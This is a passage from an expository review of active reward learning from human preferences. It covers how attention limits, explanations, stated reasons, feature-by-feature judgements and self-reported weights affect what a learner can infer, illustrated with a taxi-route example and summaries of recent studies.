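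A learner that shows only good behaviour may also learn little about how bad the alternatives are. If every optimal trajectory stays on the road, comparing them doesn't reveal the weight on leaving it, which the car may need when the road is blocked. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found a related problem in larger models. They analysed three current reward models for robots, trained mainly on successful behaviour, and found that they gave too much reward to unsafe actions, poor execution and shortcuts that human evaluators would penalise. Adding even a modest amount of real bad behaviour improved agreement with people. The size of this effect may not carry over to small linear models whose designers chose the features.

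The same restriction applies to physical robots for a different reason. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Asking Smarter Questions* that a robot can't safely perform arbitrary trajectories in front of a person, and that a safety filter would leave only acceptable ones. They used simulated videos instead.

### Making informative questions readable

A designer can also keep the informative options and make them easier to judge. The two recent tests of this idea each add something to information gain.

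*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) keeps Katz and colleagues' idea of using trajectories that are optimal for sampled weights, but chooses pairs by information gain and also changes the environment. If two sets of weights lead to the same delivery route on one map, the method looks for another map on which the best routes differ, for example one with gravel in place of grass. This recovers some of the questions that the restriction to optimal trajectories removes, but the search over environments is slow.

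Tung and colleagues tested the new method with 25 people on two tasks, carrying a cup across a table and delivering food through streets, with six questions per task. One alternative method showed random movements, which did not have to reach the goal, in random environments. In simulation, it performed about as well as the new method on the street task, partly because its movements were more varied. But with people, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.57, compared with 0.78 for the new method, and the median ease rating was 4.5 out of 7, compared with 6.0.

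The reversal suggests that simulated people are a poor test of strange questions, because they read the features directly and can judge a pointless detour as easily as a sensible route. The two methods differed in both how purposeful the movement was and how good the environments were, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the benefit. The researchers also told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics. This let them score the answers, but it didn't test whether people can work out their own preferences from such questions.

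Merker and colleagues kept the trajectories unchanged and added a sentence naming the feature that the robot was unsure about. Twelve people judged how a robot arm should carry a cup of coffee, with and without these explanations. The explanations made the questions easier to answer, reduced the reported workload and improved the learned reward. Part of the improvement in the reward may come from how the method learns, because it also treats an explained answer as evidence about the named feature alone. Participants knew the four goals of the task, and the researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, so the explanations were never misleading.

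Another weakness, which Bıyık and colleagues acknowledged, is that information gain finds easy questions only if the model of human choice is accurate. Kadokawa and colleagues address this by letting people mark a pair as impossible to decide. A second model learns to predict those marks, and the system favours pairs predicted to be decidable. It also trains each new walking style from scratch, so that the styles differ more, and rewards styles that are easy to tell apart from earlier ones. In tests with legged robots, the system needed fewer questions than earlier methods and was the only one that kept learning reliably as the pairs became harder to judge. Its reward model is more flexible than a weighted sum, but a linear learner could predict undecidable pairs in the same way.

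Explanations made the questions easier in Merker and colleagues' study, but participants' rankings of the conditions showed no significant preference for having them. Some participants liked being told which feature to look at, while one was unsure how much priority to give it over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help.

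## What happens when people notice only some of the features?

Merker and colleagues would have had no reason to tell people where to look if everyone weighed every feature in every question. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people do, so their answers depend on all of Δ, apart from random error.

Suppose the taxi company asks its rider two questions, many times each. In the first, Δ = (0.25, 0.25, −1), so the routes have equal reward and the rider picks each half the time. In the second, the routes differ only in clearance, with Δ = (0, 0, 1) and a reward difference of 0.2. With β = 10, a rider who studied both routes would pick the safer one 88 per cent of the time. But the map on the screen barely shows where the pedestrians are, and this rider picks the safer route only 52.5 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes β = 10 infers a reward difference of 0.01 and estimates the weight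 of clearance at a twentieth of its true value. More answers reduce the learner's uncertainty around this wrong estimate.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls the first question "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Xing worries more about the second kind, because a subtly misleading text or a plan with long-run risks may differ greatly from the alternative in ways that take a lot of effort to check.

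### Attention as a multiplier

The log-odds of a choice are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. Under Bradley–Terry they equal βw·Δ. Xing's model adds one term and lets β vary:

log-odds = default + attention × true reward difference.

Attention is the answer sharpness β, which can now differ from one comparison to the next. The default is whatever pushes people towards one option regardless of its reward, such as its position on the screen or its format. The true reward difference is the one the person would reach after considering everything relevant. For the taxi's clearance question, the default is 0 and attention has fallen from 10 to 0.5.

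The form comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people decide how much information to acquire given its cost. When the relevant facts cost more to find, it is rational to look less carefully, and attention equals one divided by the cost. Xing uses this theory to motivate the model but does not claim to derive the model from it.

If attention is the same in every comparison and there are no defaults, all the rewards are multiplied by one number and no ranking changes. The trouble starts when attention varies. Xing's example has three options with true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and no defaults. With one convenient choice of scale, the numbers are:

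| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | People choosing the better option | Share predicted by the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if each option has a single reward, the log-odds of A over C must equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. In people's answers, that sum is 2.4, but the log-odds of A over C are only 0.4. Since no rewards can reproduce these answers, the Bradley–Terry fit spreads the discrepancy over the three pairs. If the learner asks about each pair equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B gets the highest reward because its advantage over C is easier to see than A's advantages over B and C.

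A linear reward has the same problem, because feature differences add up in the same way. The result also depends on which questions people were asked. If they had been asked about A and B one and a half times as often as about each of the other pairs, the fit would have put A first.

### What the answers cannot separate

A more flexible model might not recover the true rewards. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. In the example, even reversed rewards, with 0 for A and 2 for C, give the same log-odds if attention is 1 throughout and the defaults in the three rows of the table are 1.4, 2.4 and 3.

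Ruling out defaults helps recover the ranking of the rewards but not their sizes. Any rewards that put A above B and B above C then fit the table, because attention levels can be chosen to match the rest of the data. With a linear model, the learner can recover somewhat more, provided attention is never zero. Without defaults, the majority always favours the option with the higher reward, so each majority narrows the possible weights in the same way as an error-free answer. Enough different values of Δ would then identify the direction of the weights. However, the learner would have to use only which option the majority chose and ignore the size of the majority, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses that size.

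Finding the majority can also take many answers. Let δ be the size of the true reward difference. When βδ is small, the chance p of a right answer is about ½ + βδ/4. The number of repetitions needed grows as 1/(p − ½)², and so as 1/(β²δ²). Xing proves a lower bound of the same form for any statistical test. For the clearance question, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 320 answers for 95 per cent confidence, and a simple majority vote needs nearly 1,100. With β = 10, the majority would be clear after a few answers.

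Halving attention therefore quadruples the number of answers needed. Choosing better questions does not avoid this unless it changes what people notice, and Xing's more general bound covers learners that adapt their questions as they go. The answers of a rider who isn't looking at all are as random as coin tosses and carry no information about the reward.

One suggestion is to record how long people take to choose. In the usual model, noisy evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward difference until it reaches one of two thresholds, so strong preferences produce fast answers. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this model to estimate a linear reward from choices and response times, which works much better than using choices alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a learner can't adapt to every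 new person's reward from examples of choices alone, but can when the examples include response times.

Xing tested the idea on existing data from 25 people, who made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took an average of 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. The sharpness of their answers varied sixfold between people.

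This is good evidence that response time reflects the size of differences people can see, but weaker evidence about differences they don't notice. If inattention slows the build-up of evidence, people choose slowly and split evenly between the options both when a large difference goes unnoticed and when a visible difference is small. Response times would distinguish the two cases only if inattentive people behaved differently in some other way, such as by guessing quickly.

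### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for signs of varying attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two language models' answers to the same prompt. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Xing split the log-odds into a part that one reward per model can reproduce and a circular part that it cannot, like the mismatch in the three-option example. The circular part made up 4.2 per cent of the total squared log-odds. In votes simulated from a perfect Bradley–Terry model, sampling noise alone produced a circular part of 2.5 per cent on average, and the circular part reached 4.2 per cent in fewer than one simulation in a hundred.

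So a single reward per model probably does not fit the pooled votes exactly. But the misfit is small, about 0.0013 bits per vote after allowing for noise, and the evidence weakens (p = 0.06) if ties count as half a win for each side. The test also does not identify the cause. The votes come from many people and many prompts, and, as Xing acknowledges, people who are each perfectly consistent can produce circles when their votes are added together. The misfit beyond noise was largest for coding prompts, which fits the attention account, since code is laborious to check. It was absent for mathematical prompts, which fits less well, but the data for single topics are too sparse to settle the question.

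A clean result would not have ruled out a problem either. If voters consistently default to concise answers or familiar formats, a single reward can fit those votes perfectly, and its scores can then be mistaken for measures of quality.

### Experiments with known differences

Economists and health researchers have studied the same problem in settings where they control what differs between the options. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, assume a linear reward but replace the Bradley–Terry rule for errors. In their model, the ease of a comparison depends on the ratio

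|w₁Δ₁ + … + w_dΔ_d| / (|w₁Δ₁| + … + |w_dΔ_d|).

The numerator of the ratio is the size of the reward difference between the two options. The denominator adds up the sizes of the differences on each feature, so they can't cancel. The ratio is 1 if one option is at least as good on every feature, and it falls towards 0 as advantages and disadvantages balance.

For the taxi rider, Δ = (0.4, 0, 0) and Δ = (1, −1, 0) both have a reward difference of 0.2, so Bradley–Terry predicts that the rider will answer each question correctly 88 per cent of the time. By Shubatt and Yang's measure, the ratios are 1 and 0.25, so the second question is much harder. Their model also predicts that a comparison gets easier if the same reward difference is concentrated in fewer features.

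They tested this with phone plans that had two, three or four kinds of charge. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data usage they knew, and could earn a bonus by picking the cheaper plan, so every question had a right answer. Each person made 50 choices, including some repeats. People contradicted their earlier choice about 5 per cent of the time when one plan was better on nearly everything, and more than four times as often when the trade-offs were strongest. Errors and response times rose too, and none of these relationships changed when the researchers controlled for the difference in total cost. Closeness in value therefore can't fully explain inconsistent answers.

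This is a problem for a learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model. The most informative questions under that model tend to have a long Δ whose parts cancel, and so a ratio near zero. The estimate of 85 made-to-order comparisons for the taxi rider relied on such pairs, so a real rider would probably have to answer more.

Shrinking Δ to a tenth of its length leaves the ratio unchanged, so the model, taken literally, implies that a barely visible trade-off is as easy to judge as an obvious one. That may be reasonable for prices printed as numbers, but it is hard to believe for two movements of a robot arm. The participants were also working out someone else's bill, which made their mistakes measurable but meant they weren't consulting their own tastes.

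Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, did ask about people's own preferences. They randomly assigned 3,320 Dutch adults to five versions of a survey. Each version had 21 choices between two health states, described by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. In some versions, three of these five attributes were the same in both options.

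| Version | Choice consistency, relative to the plain version | People who dropped out during the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 14% |
| Shades of purple for severity | no change | 10% |
| Three attributes equal | +33% | 10% |
| Three equal, differences highlighted | +64% | 8% |
| Three equal, shades of purple | +67% | 7% |

Choice consistency plays the role of β here. Choices reveal only the product of β and the weights, so Jonker and colleagues could not have measured the change in consistency by comparing two arbitrary groups of people. With random assignment, the groups should have the same preferences on average, so a difference in the product must come from the survey. The researchers also found that the survey version slightly changed the weights themselves. People who saw the plain version put extra weight on the first and last attributes on the list, and holding some attributes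 equal evened this out.

Making attributes equal loses information, because an answer reveals nothing about a feature that does not differ between the options. By a rough calculation, letting two features vary instead of five leaves two-fifths of the information, if the differences on each are as large as before. Information grows with the square of β, so a 33 per cent rise in β brings this back to about 70 per cent of the original, and a 67 per cent rise to about 110 per cent. By this estimate, overlap increases the total information only if the display also makes the differences easy to spot. Jonker and colleagues suspect that fewer than three equal attributes would be a better compromise, but they did not test this.

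The gain may come partly from features that people would otherwise skip. *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance* reports that, without overlap or colour coding, respondents attended to only two of five attributes on average. Either one raised this to three, and both together raised it to four. Survey designers seem to work within similar limits. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, a review of choice experiments, found that most studies used four to seven attributes and none used more than ten. This is a convention rather than a measured limit, but many robots and language-model reward schemes have longer feature lists.

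### Attention to one feature at a time

In Xing's model, low attention blurs a whole comparison. Skipping a feature does something worse. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own attention factor:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β₁w₁Δ₁ + β₂w₂Δ₂ + … + β_dw_dΔ_d).

One route is slightly faster than another but passes much closer to pedestrians, with Δ = (0.2, 0, −0.8). For the rider with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the reward difference is 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, so the rider would be better off with the slower route. With an attention factor of 10 on every feature, the rider picks the faster route 35 per cent of the time. If the factor for clearance drops to zero, this rises to 73 per cent. Most of the rider's answers now favour the worse route, and collecting more of them makes the mistake look more certain.

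The formula contains only the product of attention and weight, so a rider who doesn't notice pedestrians gives the same answers as one who doesn't care about them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) makes this point about demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell from this whether the laptop is unimportant or the person had too much else to think about.

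The robot can at least detect which features to ask about. A feature varies more across demonstrations when people neglect it than when they control it carefully. The expected variance differs by feature, so the method first simulates demonstrators who do and don't control each one, then compares the observed variance with both. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names any feature that people seem to have neglected and asks for new demonstrations.

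In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance worsened it by 0.018, and letting people first watch what the robot had learned worsened it by 0.016. The changes are small, but watching the robot apparently did not help people work out which feature it had misunderstood.

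### A prior with three parts

Giving another demonstration is still work for a person who struggled with the first ones, so the later paper by Merker and colleagues uses comparisons instead. It summarises what can be inferred about the weights from the demonstrations as a Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions), then adjusts that Gaussian according to how well the person taught each feature.

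For well-taught features, the prior keeps the estimated weights and their precision. For neglected features, it discards the estimate and becomes flat, so only the comparisons determine those weights. For irrelevant features, it concentrates the weights near zero, more tightly the more often a language model judged the feature irrelevant in ten separate queries. The weight vector has length at most 1, which bounds the flat part of the prior.

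Suppose the taxi's rider has driven the car on ten trips, always at a similar speed and smoothness but with widely varying clearance from pedestrians. These trips would normally be taken as evidence that clearance has little weight. The edited prior drops that evidence and keeps what the trips show about speed and smoothness. When the company then picks questions by information gain, it automatically picks routes that differ in clearance, because almost all the remaining uncertainty is about the weight on clearance.

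The second part of the method is the sentence that names the feature in doubt. In the coffee task, this feature was the distance to the laptop or to the person. The sentence continued, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The learner then sets the attention factors of all other features to zero for that answer.

In two simulated tasks, a robot arm carried either a kitchen utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop, and the simulated teacher had neglected one or two features. The edited prior without the sentence beat standard active learning by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. Editing only the irrelevant features helped less, so a large part of the benefit comes from discarding what the demonstrations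 wrongly implied about the neglected ones. When the method misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, it also discarded good information and initially did worse than a version with the correct classification.

In the coffee study with comparisons, the 12 participants answered ten questions per task under all four combinations of prior and sentence. The prior and the sentence each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and using both improved it most. The sentence also made the questions easier and their purpose clearer, and it reduced the average workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. It had no significant effect on whether people felt that the questions covered what the robot needed to learn. The two versions with the sentence ranked better on average, but not significantly. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on either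 measure.

Participants knew the goals, the method had the correct list of features, and a simulated teacher gave the initial demonstrations. So the study shows that a sentence can direct people's attention to a goal they have already accepted. It doesn't show how well the whole procedure works when the robot has to infer which features a real person is neglecting.

### When directed attention misleads

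In the simulations, the sentence helped at first but later hurt. When the teacher had neglected a single feature, the learned reward peaked after a few questions and declined as more answers came in. Adding the sentence to standard active learning made it worse in the long run in all four settings.

Answers about one feature don't show how it trades off against the others. Scaled to length 1, the taxi rider's true weights are about 0.81 for speed, 0.49 for the second feature and 0.32 for clearance. Suppose the company keeps telling the rider to focus on clearance, the rider keeps choosing the safer route, and the estimated weight of clearance climbs to 0.8. Because the length can't exceed 1, the other two estimates shrink to about 0.51 and 0.31. The rider would take a route that gains 0.6 in speed and loses 0.5 in clearance, since 0.81 × 0.6 is more than 0.32 × 0.5. The company would reject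 it, since 0.51 × 0.6 is less than 0.8 × 0.5. The rider's answers couldn't have corrected this, because the rider was ignoring speed as instructed.

Merker and colleagues propose widening the instruction as the neglected features become clearer, so that people balance several features again in later questions. They have not tested when to widen it, or whether changing the instruction halfway would confuse people. The available options may also limit what can be learned. In their kitchen example, where a robot carries a knife past a cat and a stove, few of the available movements kept clear of both, so comparisons useful for learning how to balance the two were rare.

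Pointing at a feature may also change how much it seems to matter. *The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* describes a survey on chronic lung disease with 15 attributes in several groups. In each question, a group was either folded in, with all its attributes at the same level, or folded out, with levels that could differ. Folding a group out made the choices harder and gave the group more weight. The analysts added parameters to their model for both effects. The robot's learner has no such parameter, so if the sentence makes people care more about the laptop, the learner records the increase as their preference. Asking people some of the same questions with and without the sentence would measure this increase, provided the options also differ in other features.

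## Can people be asked about the features themselves?

Merker and colleagues could tell people where to look only because the robot's features had names, such as the distance to the laptop. Names also let the taxi company ask the rider why one route was better, which parts of it were better, or how much speed should count. If people can report what drives their choices, their answers can rule out weights in the consistent set that no comparison could.

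### Asking why

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a second question: which feature is most responsible for your preference? They assume that people look for the feature with the largest contribution, meaning its weight times the size of its difference, and sometimes pick the wrong one:

P(feature f named) = exp(κ w_f|Δ_f|) / Σ_j exp(κ w_j|Δ_j|).

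Here κ measures the sharpness of the reasons, as β does for the choices. The formula needs non-negative weights, because a strongly disliked feature would otherwise be the least likely reason.

For routes A and B, with Δ = (0.4, −0.4, 0), an error-free rider's reason is redundant. A scores higher on speed and B scores higher on smoothness by the same amount, so the rider picks A exactly when speed contributes more. "A" and "A, because of speed" both mean w₁ > w₂.

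Routes A and C differ on all three features, with Δ = (0.8, 0.2, −0.4). The answer "A" means 0.8w₁ + 0.2w₂ > 0.4w₃, which leaves 78 per cent of the triangle of possible weights. Some of the remaining riders give speed no weight and chose A because it is smoother. "A, because of speed" means 0.8w₁ is larger than both 0.2w₂ and 0.4w₃. This leaves 61 per cent of the triangle, and every remaining rider gives speed a weight of at least 0.14.

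Asking for a reason adds the most information when the choice is obvious. If one route beats another by the same amount on every feature, the company already knows which one the person will choose, but the reason shows which weight is largest. That rules out two-thirds of the triangle of possible weights and conveys about 1.6 bits, more than any comparison can.

A reason can even distinguish riders whom no comparison can. In the old car, smoothness always equals 1 − speed, and error-free riders with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) give the same answer to every comparison. If the company shows them routes at (0.7, 0.3, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.7, 0.1), both prefer the first. The true rider's reason is speed, because speed, smoothness and clearance contribute 0.20, 0.12 and 0.16. The other rider's reason is clearance, because the contributions are 0.20, 0.04 and 0.32. The answer to a comparison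 depends only on the sum of the contributions, whereas the reason depends on how they compare with one another. With noise, it takes longer to distinguish the riders, because at κ = 10 the true rider names speed 47 per cent of the time and clearance 32 per cent.

Basu and colleagues assume that the choice and the reason are independent given the weights, so a person who picks the wrong option can still name the right feature. The model also allows the answer "A, because of clearance" even when A has less clearance than C. They describe a stricter version that excludes such answers but do not adopt it.

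In driving simulations by Basu and colleagues, with seven features, adding reasons sped up learning whether or not the simulated people made errors. In a small pilot with real people, the fitted sharpness of the choices was unexpectedly higher for comparisons with reasons (5.65) than for comparisons alone (1.6). At a reward difference of 0.3, that raises the share of right answers from 62 to 84 per cent. Basu and colleagues point out that their method tends to pick pairs that differ on very few features, which may be easier to judge, so giving reasons may not have helped people think more clearly.

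Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type. In ten new driving situations, they chose between the two cars trained on their answers, and 74 per cent of the time they picked the one trained with reasons. Both cars were trained on the same number of questions, but students gave two answers to each question that asked for a reason, so the study doesn't show whether asking for reasons works better than spending the same time on further comparisons.

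The students could also skip the reason. In a simulation with one set of true weights, skipping raised the learned probability of those weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. But when the method for choosing questions also accounted for possible skips, the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues suspect the drop was caused by volume removal, the score they used to pick questions.

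### What people leave unmentioned

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to judge features one by one. Someone choosing between two mushrooms also says which has the better colour, which has the better size, and so on. Each answer reveals the sign of w_jΔ_j, so it cuts the space of weights along the plane w_j = 0. The taxi company would learn nothing from this, because it already assumes that faster is better. The question is useful for a feature such as colour, where the designer can't guess which colours people prefer.

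The learner fits its reward to both sorts of answer by minimising a joint loss:

(1 − λ) × (loss on whole options) + λ × (loss on single features).

Each loss is the negative log-probability of the answers under Bradley–Terry. The first loss applies the logistic function to w·Δ. The second loss applies it to each w_jΔ_j separately, which requires a reward that splits into one part per feature. Among the values of λ that Peng and colleagues tried, 0.5 consistently worked best.

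They also ask people to describe what mattered in the choice. If someone mentions a mushroom's colour and shape, its weight probably made no difference. The learner therefore creates new comparisons by swapping the unmentioned features between the two options, and assumes the answer would stay the same. Suppose the rider prefers A to C and mentions only speed. Swapping smoothness, clearance or both produces three more comparisons, and the strictest has Δ = (0.8, −0.2, −0.4). The rider's answer then implies that 0.8w₁ > 0.2w₂ + 0.4w₃, so speed outweighs the other two features combined in this comparison. This leaves 53 per cent of the triangle, compared with 61 per cent under Basu and colleagues' reading of the same words.

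Nobody has to look at the swapped routes, so it doesn't matter whether a car could drive them, and the difference set no longer limits the cuts. But some of the invented answers may be false. In the old car, the true rider preferred the first route and named speed, which contributed 0.20, while smoothness and clearance contributed 0.12 and 0.16. Swapping only the clearances gives a reward difference of 0.20 − 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.08, so the rider would now choose the other route, but the learner records the opposite. The method is safe only if people mention everything that matters, not just the main reason. It also multiplies any mistake. With six features and one mentioned, a single remark can generate 31 extra comparisons, which the loss counts as separate evidence.

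Peng and colleagues cautiously swap only the values in the pair being compared, without assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters. Their image-based task used mushrooms with six features, each with three possible values, and rewards that depended on one, three or all six features. With simulated, error-free answers, feature judgements and swapping each sped up learning, and combining them was fastest. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, as expected if most of the benefit comes from ruling features out.

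The language-based task was flight booking, with eight features. It used 20 reward functions, such as a preference for more stops but short ones, that people had described in writing in an earlier study. GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. Although the descriptions were untidy, the method learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than comparisons alone required.

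Thirty-six people then did the mushroom task, 12 for each type of question, and each person answered 30 questions. Again the full method learned best. People who judged the features one by one took longer than those who only compared mushrooms (p = 0.03). People who judged the features and also wrote descriptions did not take significantly longer, which is surprising because they had the most to do. Groups of 12 are probably too small to settle how much effort these questions take. The researchers also gave participants the reward functions to work from, so the study shows that people can explain a rule they have in front of them, which is easier than explaining their own taste.

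### Asking for the weights

The most direct approach is to let someone set the weights. The obvious objection is that people set them badly, which is why anyone learns rewards from comparisons in the first place. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, get round this by ignoring the numbers and looking at what they make the machine do. In each question, a designer sets one or a few weights while the learner holds the others fixed. If v is the resulting list of weights, the answer model is

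P(designer chooses v) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that v produces in the training environment).

Suppose the training environment offers routes A, B and C. The company fixes the weight of smoothness at 1 and clearance at 0, and gives the rider a slider for speed that starts at zero. Below 1 the taxi takes B, and above 1 it takes A. The rider wants A, pushes the slider to 5 and is satisfied. A setting of 2 would have produced the same route, so the two settings are equally likely under the model, and the rider's choice shows only that A is better than B. The true ratio of speed to smoothness is 1.67, not 5, but the error does no harm because the setting produced the right behaviour.

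The company can deliberately fix some weights at the wrong values. If the rider could set every weight, the taxi would take A, and the company would never learn how B compares with C. So it fixes speed at 0 and smoothness at 1 and offers a slider for clearance. Route A now always scores lower than B, and the taxi takes B for settings below 1.5 and C for settings above, so the company learns from the rider's setting which of these two inferior routes is better. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of a shopper whose software already finds the best flight on today's list. She has no reason to reveal how much she dislikes overnight flights until a question excludes the best flight.

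With three routes, each slider makes the same cut as an ordinary comparison. In a richer environment, moving the slider takes the machine through many behaviours. The designer's chosen setting implies that the resulting behaviour is better than all the others the slider can produce, so one answer makes several cuts.

A person who answers the question too literally can mislead the company. If a rider ignores the map and enters the true weight of speed, 0.5, while the weight of smoothness is set to 1, the taxi will take B. The company will then conclude that B is better than A. Mindermann and colleagues count it as an advantage that people can tune weights directly without looking at trajectories, but their model of how people answer covers only those who judge the behaviour.

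The experiments used a choice among 100 flights with 20 features and a grid with 20 hot and cold objects. Questions with a single free weight worked well, and worked best when the learner also optimised the fixed weights. The method recovered a reward containing hundreds of products of features, although every question was about a linear reward. This was possible because the answers were evidence about behaviour, so the true reward did not have to be a weighted sum like the one on the slider. When the learner wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident and then performed badly in new environments. A feature absent from the training environment affects no behaviour there, so its weight stays unknown. All the designers were simulated and followed the answer model.

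### Do people know their own weights?

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people often know why they choose as they do, which psychologists have long doubted. In three studies, each of which recruited 300 people, participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

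Part of this success was easy, because about half the people in the home studies used only one attribute and just had to say which. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82, and 0.52 for films. Other participants saw someone's choices and earned a bonus for guessing the weights, but they did worse than the person who had made the choices. People therefore seem to know something about their weights that their choices alone do not reveal to an observer.

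They knew less about how they had combined the attributes, and between 35 and 47 per cent reported their method correctly. Only 40 per cent used a full weighted sum, while the others relied on shortcuts such as considering a single attribute. A linear reward can imitate some of these shortcuts, but a reason that accurately describes a shortcut may not be a good guide to the weights on every feature.

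Surveys in medicine and politics are less encouraging. In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, five-year survival accounted for 59 to 63 per cent of the total weight in lung cancer patients' choices, but 31 to 33 per cent when the study asked for weights directly. *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy* reports a wider gap. Doctors rated seven considerations as almost equally important, at 13 to 16 per cent each, but fetal safety accounted for 71 per cent of the weight in their choices. In *Support for temporary protection of displaced populations in the EU*, Czech respondents' average ratings for attributes of refugee groups ranged only from 5.2 to 5.8 on a 0 to 10 scale, while some attributes affected their choices far more than others.

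Some of this gap comes from how importance is measured. A feature's importance in a choice survey depends on how widely the survey varies it, but a direct question about importance includes no range. Swing weighting, the method used in the lung cancer study, does specify a range, so the mismatch there needs another explanation.

Reported weights can correlate highly with the true weights and still be too close to equal. If the taxi rider reported weights of (0.36, 0.33, 0.31), their correlation with the true weights would be 0.997. But for Δ = (0.5, −0.3, −0.4), the first route scores 0.08 higher than the second under the true weights and 0.04 lower under the reported ones. A learner would do better to trust the order of reported weights than their sizes. Morris and colleagues found the sizes fairly accurate, with an average error of 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their participants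 had just made 100 choices with the attributes spelled out, after being told to notice how they chose.

### When a name and a feature come apart

A rider who asks for a smooth trip may mean one without potholes, while the company computes smoothness from the car's acceleration. In that case, when the rider honestly gives "because of smoothness" as a reason, the company updates the wrong weight.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports signs of this in existing data from 1,396 people, who rated the importance of seven qualities in AI responses and then scored 29,347 responses. The researchers computed a matching text feature for each quality, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. On average, people who gave a quality high priority did not reward its text feature detectably more than other people did. They did give relatively higher scores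 to language models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. The stated priorities were therefore informative, but about the qualities readers perceived rather than the computed text features. Part of this difference may arise because averaging over many raters makes the perceived qualities less noisy.

Length, which the survey had not mentioned, was the feature most strongly associated with the scores. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight, even in later conversations, whereas people's relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this weight. A plain request about a measurable feature seems more useful to a learner than a ranking of qualities. But the comments added only 0.13 percentage points to the 65.8 per cent accuracy of predicting which of two responses a person would prefer, and the priorities added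 nothing detectable. With a median of six conversations per person, though, even the scores were too few to estimate anyone's weights precisely.

People also attach different meanings to the same feature name. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features (2025)* reports a study that asked people about one feature at a time in different situations. For a robot's distance from a person, six of the 12 participants described similar preferences and the other six described five variants. A designer can let people teach the robot the feature they have in mind as well as its weight.

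### Names supplied by a language model

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from features without names. A language model turns each option into a list of 4,096 numbers, and 20 choices per person aren't enough to determine that many weights. So a second language model writes reasons for choosing either option in many pairs and condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The learner finds the direction in the 4,096 numbers that best matches each name, and then has only ten weights to learn.

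This predicted unseen choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points in an experiment on dilemmas with 450 people and by 6.8 points in one on films with 449. The names explain only part of this improvement, since ten unnamed directions, picked because the options varied most along them, did equally well on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas. The stronger argument for names is that people can respond to them.

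After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their tastes and could keep or remove each one. Others could adjust them on a five-step scale running from "skip" to "love". The gains in accuracy, beyond those from the named dimensions alone, were uneven:

| Feedback on the inferences | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adjust on a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

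The feedback helped most after only a few choices, when those choices provided little information. But people preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes in all four cases, including the one where accuracy did not improve. A learner that asks "is this why you chose it?" therefore has to check the answer against further choices.

### What is lost without names

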